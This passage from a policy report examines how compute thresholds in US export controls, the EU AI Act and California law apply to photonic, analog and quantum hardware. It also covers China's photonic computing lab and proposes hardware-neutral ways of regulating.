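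The definition of TPP itself seems not to have changed. A copy of the export regulations that CustomsMobile last checked in late August still requires applicants to calculate TPP from the same technical notes.

A separate US definition of a supercomputer has a similar gap. KPMG quotes it as a system with at least 100 petaflops (10¹⁷ FLOP a second) of 64-bit performance, or 200 petaflops of 32-bit performance, within 41,600 cubic feet. In a hall full of 8-bit photonic processors, only the digital chips could count toward either threshold.

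### Separate rules for quantum computers

The US restricts exports of quantum computers based on their number of qubits and their error rate. Under a rule from September 2024, a machine with 34 to 99 physical qubits needs an export license if its two-qubit operations fail at most once in 10,000 times. For 100 to 199 qubits, the limit is once in 1,000. The error limit rises further for larger machines, and those with 2,000 or more qubits need a license at any error rate. The rule also covers certain components, such as control electronics and very cold refrigerators.

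Quantinuum's Helios has 98 qubits and fails about once in 1,000 operations, so its error rate is ten times the first limit. With two more qubits, it would roughly meet the second. Even the smallest designs for the FeMoco calculation and for breaking RSA-2048 need more than 6,000 physical qubits, so the rule would cover all of them. The rule doesn't need a FLOP count, and its main purpose is to limit code-breaking and military uses, not AI. Its weakness is that controls on shipping a machine don't by themselves stop a foreign customer from renting time on it remotely.

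### Counting a training run that uses light

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce any serious risks and report serious incidents. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations".

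Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion weights on 30 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) = 1.26 × 10²⁵ FLOP

which is over the EU threshold. Running the network forwards takes a third of this, or 4.2 × 10²⁴. If photonic processors did that third and only the GPUs' work counted, the total would be 8.4 × 10²⁴, and the model would escape the presumption.

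This argument is weak, although the Act gives it some basis by defining a FLOP as an operation involving floating-point numbers, a digital format. The processors would take in and return digital numbers, and Commission guidance from 2025 lets developers estimate compute from the numbers of weights and tokens, which are the same on any hardware. The guidance also allows a second method, which multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, average utilization and the training time. The two methods can give different results for analog hardware. For example, the small photonic chip built by Meyer and colleagues averages four measurements to reduce its errors, so the second method could count four times as many operations as the first.

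Some analog calculations have no obvious FLOP count. A circuit like Anatrix's, for example, solves matrix equations by letting currents settle. With 512 unknowns, the grid has 512² devices, so counting one MAC (two FLOP) for each gives about 524,000 FLOP. A digital computer using standard elimination needs about ⅔ × 512³, or 89 million. Either count is defensible, but they differ by a factor of about 170.

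For quantum computers the range is far wider. A regulator could count IBM's original sampling experiment, which used 70 logical qubits, in at least three ways:

| What the regulator counts | Approximate total |
|---|---|
| Two-qubit operations in all the runs, including discarded ones | 10¹⁰ |
| FLOP that Manabe and colleagues' GPUs could have done while checking the results | 6 × 10²⁰ at most |
| FLOP to simulate the circuit by updating all 2⁷⁰ amplitudes at every operation | 10²⁵ |

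A 16-minute experiment unrelated to AI would reach the EU threshold under the last method. The middle figure depends on the best simulation method known at the time, so a better algorithm would change the official size of an old calculation.

This matters little while no quantum algorithm makes large models cheaper to train. It could first matter in practice for training data, because the Act's preamble includes the compute used to generate synthetic data in training compute, and Tomašev and colleagues propose using quantum computers to generate such data.

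### China's photonic computing effort

China has the strongest reason to look for hardware that US controls don't reach. On 10 June 2026, the Shanghai Key Laboratory of Integrated Photonic Computing Chips and Systems opened at Shanghai Jiao Tong University to work on chip designs, optical components, algorithms and commercial uses. *China opens photonic computing lab to bypass US chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) describes it as a joint effort with Lightelligence, which makes the PACE processor. Lightelligence's shares rose about 380% on their first day of trading in Hong Kong in April.

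Its director, Zou Weiwen, calls photonic computing "an important pathway for achieving breakthroughs in computing power", but cautions that researchers must solve fundamental scientific problems before the technology reaches its theoretical performance (Jiang, 2026, *Facing US chip curbs, China launches photonics lab to power AI*).

The Shanghai Science and Technology Commission's *关于上海市2025年度高水平机构建设运行计划“重点实验室”筹建立项的通知* (2025) approved preparations for ten new laboratories, two of them for photonic computing. One of the two will study brain-inspired optical chips for use outside data centers.

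China's interest also predates the US chip controls of October 2022. The National Key R&D Program had already set up a photonics program for 2021 to 2025, with optical computing and storage as one of three themes. The photonics program planned to spend 359 million yuan, roughly $50 million, on the projects it invited in 2022. This is evidence of long-standing interest, but the sum is only about a ninth of what investors gave Unconventional AI in a single round, so it isn't evidence of a crash effort.

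### What older factories can make

Infrared light has a wavelength of over 400 nanometers inside silicon, so the channels that guide it are usually hundreds of nanometers wide. A factory that can print features of a few nanometers has little advantage in making them. Ordinary commercial factories have already made such chips, including the MIT photonic processor that Semiconductor Engineering's *Research Bits* describes. China could therefore make the optical parts itself.

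A photonic computer's electronics are harder to make than its optical parts. Lightmatter's processor has about 50,000 transistors for every photonic component. A complete system needs fast converters, digital circuits for the steps that light does badly, and usually high-bandwidth memory, which is also under US export controls. Older factories can make the converters and digital circuits, but theirs use more energy than those from newer factories.

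The energy budget for photonic processors assumes 1 picojoule per conversion or weight setting. Suppose older electronics raise that to 4. With a 256 × 256 matrix and weights reused 1,000 times, each MAC would take about 0.035 picojoules, not counting the laser and memory. The H200 uses about 0.7 picojoules per MAC when it doesn't skip zeros, or 20 times as much. If each weight were used only once, the photonic processor would take about 4 picojoules per MAC, nearly six times the H200's figure. So photonics could in principle make up for China's older factories when a model reads long prompts, but not when it writes an answer for a single user.

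Analog flash chips might be another way around the limits. US limits on equipment for Chinese factories treat this type of flash memory as advanced if it has 128 layers or more, and IBM and Micron's analog chip has 48 layers. A Chinese company could build similar memory without reaching that threshold, though the logic chip bonded to it might need a more advanced process.

None of this has yet given China a substitute for GPUs. Export controls still restrict the hardware used to train large models, and the photonic processors that might avoid those controls are too slow or too specialized to replace that hardware. Overestimating this workaround could still do harm by intensifying the race to build advanced AI.

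### Rules that don't depend on the type of chip

Watson objects that compute rules miss photonics. The easiest fix would be to remove the word "digital" from the US rule and count every multiply-accumulate operation, whether transistors, currents or light perform it. This would cover most photonic and analog processors, but a chip with 19% errors would count the same as an equally fast exact one unless the bureau also defined an effective bit length for noisy results.

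A second approach is to compare all hardware with a familiar chip. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, proposed a treaty that would monitor any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Applying that threshold to photonic hardware would require deciding how many photonic processors equal one H100. It would take about 15 of Lightmatter's by TPP, but the number would be different for generating text, and no H100 equivalent would describe a quantum computer well.

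Regulators could settle such questions by having a laboratory time each machine on standard jobs, such as training a small reference model, instead of relying on the maker's peak figures. The January rule already requires independent tests of chips bound for China. But developers design models around their hardware, so a machine that did badly on a standard transformer might do very well on a model built for it, and regulators would find out late.

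Hodgkins and colleagues study a different approach, in which mechanisms built into the hardware let developers prove how they use their chips. A photonic processor could include such a mechanism in its digital control circuits, which handle all the data entering and leaving the optical core. But the processor's maker would have to cooperate, and a startup with few customers has little reason to pay for the mechanism before anyone requires it.

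The most general option is to regulate models by what they can do. The EU partly does this. The Commission can apply the stricter duties to a model below 10²⁵ FLOP because of its abilities or number of users, for example. It can also change the threshold as hardware and algorithms improve. The machine learning researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed threshold to work well. That same year, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study AI governance, defended thresholds as a first filter for choosing which models to inspect more closely.

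One advantage of a compute-based filter over tests of a model's abilities is that developers can estimate compute before training begins, when there is nothing yet to test. For photonic and analog machines that multiply matrices, regulators can keep this advantage by using the numbers of weights and tokens, without deciding what counts as an operation. They would need a new measure only for machines that learn in some other way.
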